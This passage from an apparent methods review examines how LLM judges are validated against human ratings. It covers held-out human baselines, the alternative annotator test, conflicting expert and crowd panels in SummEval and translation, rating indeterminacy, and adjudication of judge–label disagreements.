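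They are right that the judge does not reproduce the majority's verdicts. But an individual person might not do so either, and the table can't show whether the judge is better or worse than a sixth person would be. The three raters from the start of this section show why. Here are their results, with the items sorted by whether the raters agreed:

| Items in the example | Share of items | Two raters agree | Equally accurate judge agrees with majority |
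|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 37% | 100% | 67% |
| Two against one | 63% | 33% | 58% |
| All items | 100% | 58% | 61% |

The judge scores far below the raters on the clear items and far above them on the disputed ones, although it is exactly as likely as a rater to label any given item correctly. Both gaps arise because the items were sorted by whether the raters agreed. An item often lands in the disputed group because a rater made a mistake, so human mistakes are unusually common there. The judge's labels played no part in the sorting, so it makes mistakes in that group at its usual rate. On the clear items, the raters agree 100% of the time by definition, and no new rater could be expected to match that.

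Even a judge with no ability benefits from disagreement among the human raters. Elangovan and colleagues simulated two human labels per item and added a labeller that answered at random. It seemed to do well when many of the human labels conflicted, and its poor performance became clear only as the share of consistent labels grew. When two people disagree about an item, their agreement on it is zero, so a third label cannot do worse. In the example above, a coin flip would match the majority on half of the two-against-one items, while pairs of raters agree on 33% of them.

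### Matched baselines in software engineering

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a judge's apparent lead remains in a fair comparison. It reanalyses human ratings from three earlier studies of LLM judges in software engineering, using the judge that performed best in each study.

GPT-4-turbo judged 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, which three people had each rated for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. GPT-4 judged 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record a change to their code. Six people had rated how well each message described the change and how well it explained the reason. Mistral Large judged 124 pieces of Java code that nine students had rated for readability. This makes nine comparisons, counting the Java and Python summaries separately.

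The reference label was the median human rating. For a matched human baseline, the researchers held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. The table shows four of the nine comparisons, again in Krippendorff's alpha.

| What people rated | Humans with one another | Judge with the median | Held-out human with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy of Python summaries | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
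| Commit message describes the change | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit message explains the reason | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The held-out human beats the judge in all nine comparisons, including the last two rows, where the judge appears to beat humans if one looks only at how well the humans agree with one another. Some of the evidence is weak, because the gap for explaining the reason is only 0.03 and the readability gap is not statistically significant. But comparing the judge with one rater at a time also favoured the humans in all nine cases, and the confidence interval included zero only for readability.

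The researchers then looked at the disputed items, the half of the commit messages whose six ratings for explaining the reason were spread over at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4's agreement with the median of these ratings was 0.63, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.40, an apparent lead of about 0.24 before rounding. A held-out human reached 0.57, so GPT-4's lead over that human was only 0.06 and not statistically significant.

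This matched comparison still used the same ratings to select the messages and to calculate the human baseline. To separate these uses, a *split-panel control* had three raters decide which messages counted as disputed, while the other three supplied the median and the human baseline. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across all 20 ways of choosing the first three raters. GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07 over individual raters, but that comparison again used all six raters both to select the messages and to calculate the baseline.

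Where all three raters gave a code summary different scores for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out human by 0.43 in both languages, a statistically significant lead. Three raters are too few to split, so He and colleagues used a different control and put a human in the judge's role. Each rater in turn served as the "judge", while the other two raters' scores determined which summaries were disputed and supplied the reference label and the human baseline.

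With the held-out human rater in the judge's place, the human led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. This rater came from the same panel as the two raters they were compared with, so the lead can only come from the selection of disputed summaries. Against the same two raters on the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo had smaller leads of 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its original lead of 0.43 is therefore no evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

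Selecting clear items by human agreement inflates the human score on those items, as the three-rater example predicts. On commit messages that all six raters scored identically, human agreement is 1.00 by definition. When the clear messages were selected using only five raters' scores and the sixth rater was held out, human agreement fell to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly below these figures, so the sorting doesn't fully explain its shortfall on clear messages. Elangovan and colleagues' table doesn't show whether the same is true for MNLI.

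### Newer judges on the same ratings

He and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Over all items, each of the three models scored significantly below the held-out human in all nine comparisons. Each agreed with the median more closely than the older judges did in at most four of the nine. For explaining the reason behind a commit, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4.

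These models probably understand commit messages at least as well as GPT-4, so part of the shortfall may come from how they use the rating scale. Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha falls if a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than people. The researchers also reused the original prompts word for word, and the commit-message prompt was the best of several that the earlier study had tried with its own models. The results show that newer models do not automatically give the scores these panels would give, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models can tell a good message from a bad one.

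The clearest exception was CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents score an item separately and then negotiate a common score. On readability it reached 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a held-out student. The lead became significant in a stricter check that scored CodeVisionary and the student against the same eight people. He and colleagues also devised a summary score that gives more weight to items on which the humans agree. On this scale, 0 represents random scoring and 1 represents the humans' agreement with one another. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but He and colleagues warn that a value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgment. The students agreed so little with one another that a system can come closer to the middle of the panel than a typical student just by being less erratic.

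### Human parity in translation

Claims of "human parity" appeared earlier in machine translation. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give machine translations and human ones. The paper claimed parity for its own system, but noted that parity in this sense does not mean a system is better than humans or free of errors, and that the result applies to a particular test set and set of human translations.

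Later work showed how much such a result depends on the design of the test. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) looked only at texts originally written in Chinese and found a significant difference between the human and machine translations, both in a new evaluation and in the original study's data. It also considered how proficient the evaluators were at translation and whether they could see the surrounding sentences, though it had only five evaluators and one language direction. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) tested how the choice of raters, the context they see and the quality of the human translations affect the outcome.

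Translation researchers now ask the same question about evaluators. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) cites Proietti, Perrella and Navigli's 2025 paper, *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* Evaluators could easily meet the 2018 definition of parity in small studies, which rarely find significant differences. Mistral Large would have reached parity with a held-out student on code readability, despite scoring 0.28 to the student's 0.40, because 124 items were too few to show that the difference was significant.

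### The alternative annotator test

A better test makes the judge fail unless the data show that it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a procedure. It needs at least three human annotators and, by their estimate, between 50 and 100 items that several of them have labelled. The steps are:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person left out. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
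2. Find the percentage of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and the percentage on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators against whom the judge wins, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

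In symbols, the judge wins against annotator j if the data support

$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

where each ρ is one of the percentages from step 2, written as a proportion. The winning rate is easy to confuse with the disagreement win rate, for which an adjudicator decides who was right in each dispute. Nobody decides who was right in this test.

The allowance, ε, exists because a researcher may accept slightly worse labels from a judge that is much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

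Suppose a judge and an expert tie on 60% of essays, the expert is closer to the other experts on 25%, and the judge is closer on 15%. Ties count for both, so the judge's proportion is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.85. With ε at 0.2, the judge has to exceed only 0.65, so it wins if there are enough essays to make the result significant. If the same happens with every expert, the judge has a winning rate of 1.0 although it did worse than each of them. With ε at 0.1, the judge would have to exceed 0.75 and would not win, so a winning rate means little without the value of ε.

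Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on SummEval, the set of human-rated summaries, or on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations. On SummEval, adding four examples with human labels raised the average winning rate of two models above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the spread of the models' scores closer to that of the humans' scores. This fits the suspicion that the newer judges did poorly in software engineering partly because of how they used the scale. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model they tried passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

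The test works poorly if each person labels only a few items. Bamberger and colleagues could not use the winning rate because ten pairs per participant were too few to test the judge against any one person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three researchers behind the original test, solves this by pooling the annotators. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how this changes agreement among the three. By default, the judge passes if the data show that disagreement grows by less than 10%.

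Omar and colleagues applied the new test to 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When they counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, the number of passes rose to 95, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the method after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, agreement within the panel rose when the judge replaced a person. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool.

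### What a pass justifies

If the researcher accepts the loss that the allowance permits, a pass justifies using the judge in place of one more annotator of the same kind on the same task, but not in place of the whole panel. With enough items, the judge from the start of this section would pass, because it is as accurate as each of the three raters. But replacing all three with that judge would lower the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 70%. Running the judge three times and taking a vote would help only to the extent that its mistakes differ between runs.

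Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak annotators. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge answering at random could pass their version of the test when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. In the study of persuasive arguments, human agreement was 0.118.

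Some direct evidence links passing the test to accuracy. In simulations with 200 items and known correct labels, 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed Omar and colleagues' test, but fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges did. They also tried the test on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels, which individual people label correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

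When raters' mistakes are mostly scattered, as they probably are for photographs of cats and trucks, closeness to other raters is a good guide to accuracy. This may not hold for writing quality and persuasiveness, because raters can share a bias. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the judge limits any test based on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, their test still accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges, but this result depends on the form the bias takes. The judge in the previous section that favored tidy grammar twice as strongly as the teachers did would do well in a held-out comparison.

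Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge does best on their test by always predicting the panel's majority vote or, for numerical ratings, its mean. Like other agreement statistics, a held-out comparison therefore cannot show that a judge is better than the reference label. A judge can fail the test because it is more accurate than the panel, and the result would look the same if it had failed through ordinary mistakes.

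## How the verdict changes with the choice of human raters and questions

A held-out comparison measures a judge against one more rater from the same panel, but a different panel can reverse the result. Narayanan demonstrated this in November 2026 with SummEval, a dataset of human-rated summaries. Most datasets contain labels from a single group of people or merge the labels of several groups, but SummEval has separate ratings of the same summaries from two panels.

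### One judge and two panels

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected 16 systems' summaries of each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), fluency (whether each sentence reads well), consistency (whether the article supports everything in the summary) and relevance (whether the summary contains only what is important). The experts had all written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers had good records on at least 10,000 earlier tasks and earned about $12 an hour. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores, and they used the experts' ratings for the rest of their work.

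Narayanan had six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, score the same summaries. The table shows correlations for the largest model.

| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
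| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's scores look respectable when compared with the experts' ratings but worthless when compared with the crowd's. On relevance, a held-out expert correlates with the other two experts at 0.60, about the same as the judge does. On the other criteria, the held-out expert's correlation is 0.72 to 0.93.

A weak judge doesn't seem to explain the low correlation with the crowd, because the experts predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does. From the smallest judge to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but no judge correlated with the crowd above 0.073 on any criterion.

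Noise in the crowd's ratings doesn't explain the gap. The average of five crowdworkers' ratings has a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83 on every criterion, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts' average. Correcting for noise would raise the judge's best correlation with the crowd only from 0.07 to 0.08.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports much the same pattern for two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both agree far more with the experts than with the crowd on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, however, both judges and the crowd have negative agreement with the experts. Both judges gave much lower fluency scores than the experts, which lowers Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic used here.

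### What each panel's ratings distinguish

To find out what the two panels were responding to, Narayanan grouped the 1,600 scores by the system that wrote the summary and calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the scores' variance that lies between the group averages. It is 0 if all systems have the same average score and 1 if the system completely determines the score. Narayanan then repeated the calculation with the scores grouped by article. Group averages differ a little by chance, so the table includes the η² that randomly shuffled scores would produce. The ranges cover the four criteria.

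| Whose scores | Share of variance between systems | Share of variance between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled scores | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Largest judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |

The crowd's scores separate the 16 systems no better than shuffled scores do. Instead, the crowdworkers tended to score all the summaries of some articles higher than all the summaries of others. The crowd's labels are therefore useless for comparing summarization systems, which is SummEval's purpose, and checking only their reliability would not have revealed the problem.

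System and article together explain only about a sixth of the variance in the crowd's average scores, although more than four-fifths of that variance is reliable. Summary length explains little of the rest, because it barely correlates with the crowd's scores. The crowd's overall score correlates with the experts' at only 0.068. The correlation should be higher if, as Fabbri and colleagues suspected, crowdworkers let one overall impression determine all four scores.

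A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another just as much and the differences between articles would remain, but the differences between systems would disappear. This is only a possibility, but agreement among the crowdworkers can't rule it out.

Narayanan concludes that the panels are not interchangeable, but does not claim that the experts are right. Separating the systems is an easy test. A panel that rated only summary length would pass it, because length has a between-systems share of 0.34, as high as the experts' best figure.

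The panels also followed different protocols, though both received the same instructions. The crowdworkers rated once, while the experts returned for a second round in which they reviewed large disagreements and could see one another's scores. In the first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). After the second, the experts' alpha was 0.71. Some of their reliability therefore comes from the review, and Narayanan warns against using the result to judge crowdworkers' skill.

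It is hard to tell how common such splits are. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate judges, and only SummEval had the separate panels and detailed ratings needed to repeat the whole analysis.

LLM judges do not always side with experts over crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which both groups compared chatbot replies. On items where the crowd majority and the expert majority differed, three judges matched the crowd more often than the experts, by 6 to 12 percentage points. In the clearest case, the judge matched the crowd on 46.3% of items and the experts on 34.0%. One untested explanation is that developers train models on preferences they buy from crowdworkers. The gap is small compared with another result in the same paper, in which one judge contradicted itself on more than half of 500 items when only the format of the answer changed.

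### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem before LLM judges were common. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks systems by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate ten sets of translations from WMT's 2020 contest in each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Each set was produced by a machine or a human translator. The professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment, instead of giving an overall score. Major errors usually carried a five-point penalty and minor errors a one-point penalty.

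The new ranking was very different. WMT's raters had put one human translation into German last of the ten, while the professionals put it third, ahead of every machine translation. The translation was deliberately free, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that less skilled raters prefer literal ones. For the Chinese-English systems, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

Researchers had been testing automatic metrics, the programs that score translations, by how well they matched WMT's human ratings. Almost all the metrics agreed with the professionals' ranking better than WMT's ratings did. A metric could therefore look poor because of flaws in the human ratings.

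However, this comparison covered only machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for English. The metrics were better than the old ratings at ranking the machine systems, but they mostly didn't reflect the professionals' clearest finding, that the human translations were better.

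Both the raters and the task had changed, so expertise alone didn't explain the difference. WMT's raters for translations into German were researchers and translators, while its raters for translations into English were crowdworkers who compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues also had other professionals and a new group of crowdworkers score the translations from 0 to 6. The professionals' ranking mostly matched the one from error marking. The crowdworkers' ranking came close to it for German but not for English. On individual segments, the professionals' scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so the form of the question affected which translations even experts rated highly.

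### When an item has several defensible ratings

Suppose a comment is toxic if the writer meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke, and nothing shows which the writer intended. A careful rater might find both answers reasonable, but a yes-or-no question allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement between raters because a single rater can consider several ratings correct.

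One proposal is to ask each rater for a *response set*, meaning every rating the rater considers reasonable. The table shows an invented example in which two judges each rate the same comment many times.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both reasonable | Chooses "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
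| Judge B | 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 45% |

The humans and judge A hold identical views, but when forced to choose, undecided humans split evenly while judge A always calls a doubtful comment toxic. The human majority label is therefore "not toxic", and judge A gets it wrong. Judge B matches the label and the humans' exact 45–55 split, although it never finds both answers reasonable.

Suppose a website wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Based on the humans' full answers, this comment meets that threshold. Judge A would remove it and judge B would keep it, so the usual test selects the wrong judge.

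More raters would not solve the problem, because the humans' forced choices would look the same if 45% accepted only "toxic", 55% accepted only "not toxic" and nobody was undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right. A clearly defined "maybe" option is enough.

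Where that isn't possible, they compare the share of humans who accept each rating with the share of the judge's answers that accept it, and add up the squared differences. In the example, judge A has an error of zero. Judge B is off by 0.15 on each rating, for an error of 0.045.

In the published experiments, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In a version with eight models, the standard test ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight at reproducing human decisions about which comments to remove, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse.

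These results rest on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed some probability that a rater who chose, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. The experiments therefore show how badly the standard test can fail, but not how often it fails with real raters. When the simulated raters seldom accepted more than one answer, a forced-choice statistic that compares the whole spread of answers did nearly as well as the new method.

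The remedy requires fairly little new labeling, even for old datasets. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into forced choices, and using that estimate to select judges worked almost as well as using full response sets. But the resulting measure is still an agreement statistic, so it can't show that a judge is more accurate than the human raters.

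### Ratings that people do not repeat

Some labels do not express any lasting view. In a paper on chatbot training, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguished genuine preferences from answers people give because a task requires one. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same material more than once. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help on three occasions, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version of the request 0.

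Those are extreme cases, but milder ones were common. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, the figure was 36%, but this includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful. Among pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

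Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers are not purely random, so a larger panel would not average them out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

The reversals show that a judge's agreement with the majority can depend heavily on which raters a researcher keeps. They don't prove that the new verdicts are better. A person who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting consistent raters may just select severe ones.

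Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to LLM judges, since validating a judge against human ratings assumes that the ratings measure something stable. If people have no view about an item, a judge's agreement with their answers means little. The judge may even agree for a bad reason, for instance because the same wording sways both. Repeating questions would expose many of these unstable labels, but someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady answers even if the researcher wanted to know whether a reply was comforting.

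### Does preferring the experts beg the question?

Dismissing SummEval's crowdworkers in favour of its experts arguably assumes a particular view of what makes a summary good. News summaries are for ordinary readers, and crowdworkers are closer to ordinary readers than summarization researchers are. If "coherent" means easy for the public to follow, crowdworkers seem the natural raters. Citing the judge's agreement with the experts as evidence for the experts would be circular if their ratings were then used to validate the judge.

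Experts' own scores can also change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. The experts gave the same score 37.5% of the time, and the other scores moved by one point. (The sample may have been small, since every percentage reported for this exercise is a multiple of 12.5%.) The experts' written criteria also didn't fully account for their scores. When the researchers edited a small language model to imitate each of nine experts, adding the expert's stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of them. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described their reasoning inaccurately.

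Anyone who accepts SummEval's definition of consistency, that a summary should contain only statements the article supports, has reason to reject the crowd's consistency labels, whatever they think of experts. Both panels were given this definition. Four of the systems copy sentences from the article, so they have little opportunity to invent facts. The experts gave these systems averages of 4.97 to 4.99 out of 5, and gave 3.27 to the weakest of the systems that write their own sentences. The crowd's scores did not separate the systems at all.

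Individual texts can support the same reply. One summary that Fabbri and colleagues print contains the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The repetition is an obvious fault in the writing, and Fabbri and colleagues found the summary factually correct, which supports the experts' scores. But Fabbri and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples can't show how often the experts were right, and later reviewers overturned some of SummEval's labels. Still, another translator can check the professional translators' error marks by looking at the marked words, which isn't possible with a bare score.

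The reply is much weaker for relevance. Which facts in a news story are important depends on who is reading and why, and the experts agreed with one another less on relevance than on any other criterion. A judge whose scores correlate with theirs at 0.59 may be rating the better summaries higher, or it may only be matching three researchers' idea of what matters in the news.

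## Re-examining the cases where judge and human label disagree

Agreement statistics count how often a judge and the human labels differ, but they don't show which is right. To find out, someone can review the disputed items and decide each one, a process called *adjudication*. The judge's *disagreement win rate* is the share of disputes decided in its favour. If the adjudicator were perfect, a high win rate would prove that the judge is more accurate than the human labels. In practice, what the win rate shows depends heavily on what the adjudicator saw and which items they reviewed.

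### What a win rate implies about accuracy

Suppose every item has a correct answer, yes or no. Where the judge and the label agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these items contribute equally to the accuracy of each. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The whole difference in accuracy therefore comes from the disputed items. If D is the share of items in dispute and w is the win rate, the judge alone is right on Dw of all items and the label alone on D(1 − w), which gives

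$$\text{judge accuracy} - \text{label accuracy} = Dw - D(1-w) = D(2w-1)$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time and the labels are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, then only the judge is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of items, and only the label is right on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. They disagree on 26% of items, and the judge is right in 69% of those cases. Putting 26% and 69% into the formula gives the judge's lead of 10 percentage points.

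The identity holds even if the errors are not independent, and using it doesn't require checking the items where the judge and the labels agree. But it gives only the difference between the two accuracies. A judge that is right 60% of the time and labels that are right 50% of the time could also disagree on 26% of items, with the judge winning 69% of those disagreements. A win rate means little without the disagreement rate. If the judge and the labels disagreed on only 3% of items, winning 69% of the disagreements would put the judge ahead by about 1 percentage point.

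If there are more than two possible answers, or if the adjudicator can call a dispute undecidable, the lead is the number of disputes the judge wins minus the number the label wins, divided by the number of all items.

Small reviews are unreliable even with a perfect adjudicator. With 100 items, the adjudicator in the example would side with the judge in about 18 disagreements and with the labels in about 8. If the judge and the labels were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

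### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

An adjudicator can accept a wrong verdict from the judge or reject a right one. If f is the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that the adjudicator accepts, and g is the share of its right verdicts that the adjudicator rejects, the win rate will read

$$w_{\text{measured}} = w(1-g) + (1-w)f$$

Suppose the judge and the labels are equally accurate, so the judge's true win rate when they disagree is 50%. If the adjudicator accepts all of the judge's correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, the measured win rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. If the judge and the labels disagree on 26% of items, the judge will appear 7.8 points more accurate than the labels, even though the two are equal. With the same adjudicator, a judge that truly wins only 40% of disagreements, and is therefore 5 points less accurate than the labels, would have a measured win rate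 of 58% and appear 4 points more accurate.

Errors that favour neither side do less harm. An adjudicator who is wrong 30% of the time, whichever side is right, would measure the true win rate of 69% as 58% and the lead of 10 points as 4. Such errors shrink a lead but can't reverse it, as long as the adjudicator is right more than half the time.

Adjudicators may favour one side for several reasons. They may see a fluent explanation from the judge but only a bare label from the human. They may know which verdict came from a machine and trust it too much or too little. They may also share one side's biases. If teachers in general overrate tidy grammar, an adjudicator who is a teacher will tend to uphold the teachers' labels. Similarly, an adjudicator that is a language model may make the same mistakes as the judge.

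### Label errors in factual-consistency datasets

When the dispute is about factual consistency, adjudicators can check the statement against a source text. Nahum and colleagues did this in 2024 to look for errors in four datasets, and the mislabelled sentence about Hillary Clinton's nomination comes from their review. They averaged the answers of four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with four prompts. Two members of the research team then re-labelled every item on which the averaged answer disagreed with the original label. They saw the items in shuffled order, without the original label or the models' answer.

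The published rates of disagreement and label error are enough to calculate how the ensemble fared against the labels. Each row covers 160 items.

| Dataset | Items in dispute | Wrong labels | Ensemble's win rate | Ensemble's lead over the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% | −6 points |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% | +8 points |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% | −1 point |
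| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% | −10 points |

The ensemble found many real errors, but it was more accurate than the labels on only one of the four datasets. Across all 640 items, it was right in 46% of its disagreements with the labels. Nahum and colleagues concluded that models perform better than the original labels had suggested, and correcting the labels did raise GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. However, the original labels could still be more accurate than the models.

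The ensemble was right much more often when its confidence was high. When it put more than 95% probability on an answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Someone could therefore improve these datasets by changing only the labels that the ensemble contradicts with high confidence. When the researchers reversed such labels in training data, a smaller model improved by up to 4%, while reversing the same number at random did not help.

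The adjudicators found the disputed items hard, agreeing on only 75.7% of them before discussion. If each was equally likely to err in either direction and their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 14% of the time. After discussion they agreed on 93.2%, though they may have agreed on some wrong answers.

Nahum and colleagues also tried their method on SummEval, treating the crowdworkers' ratings as the labels to correct and the experts' ratings as the truth. Again, the more confident the models were, the more often their ratings were closer than the crowd's to the experts'. This is a weak test, because the crowd's ratings hardly distinguish one summarization system from another, and almost any competent judge would match the experts more closely.

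### Two models against the labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar review with newer models in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared summaries with the original news articles. Each model explained its verdict and quoted the first phrase that the article did not support, or answered "none". The summaries came from two datasets with expert labels, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. A summary counted as disputed unless the label and both models agreed. Two adjudicators reviewed all 41 disputed summaries from QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 from SummEval.

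When the two models agreed with each other and contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 (87%) in SummEval. When only Gemini contradicted the label, they sided with Gemini in 6 of 8 cases in QAGS-C and 20 of 27 in SummEval. When only GPT-5 Mini contradicted it, they sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 1 of 12 cases in QAGS-C and 3 of 10 in SummEval.

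A researcher normally uses one judge and has to accept all of its verdicts. GPT-5 Mini was found right in 16 of its 33 disagreements with the QAGS-C labels, so by the identity it was no better than the labels. Gemini was found right in 21 of its 29, which implies a lead of 5.5 points over the labels.

The review itself had several weaknesses. The adjudicators were the paper's first and last authors, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. They also saw the original label along with each model's reason and quoted phrase. The published counts show how closely their decisions followed those quotations:

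| Disputed summaries | Ruled hallucinated in QAGS-C | Ruled hallucinated in SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model quoted an unsupported phrase | 29 of 30 | 65 of 71 |
| Neither model did | 5 of 11 | 8 of 29 |

This could be entirely proper. A quoted phrase is easy to check against the article, and a model that reads every sentence with the same care may find errors that three experts missed. But an adjudicator who has just read a confident explanation of why a phrase is unsupported may also accept a quibble. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quotations can influence adjudicators, and their design can't distinguish real errors the experts missed from quibbles the adjudicators were persuaded to accept.

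A rule for deadlocks favoured the models more directly. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the case. When both models opposed the label, their answer always won a deadlock, because one adjudicator's vote gave it three of the five. The adjudicators initially disagreed on 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases, so the rule decided at most that many.

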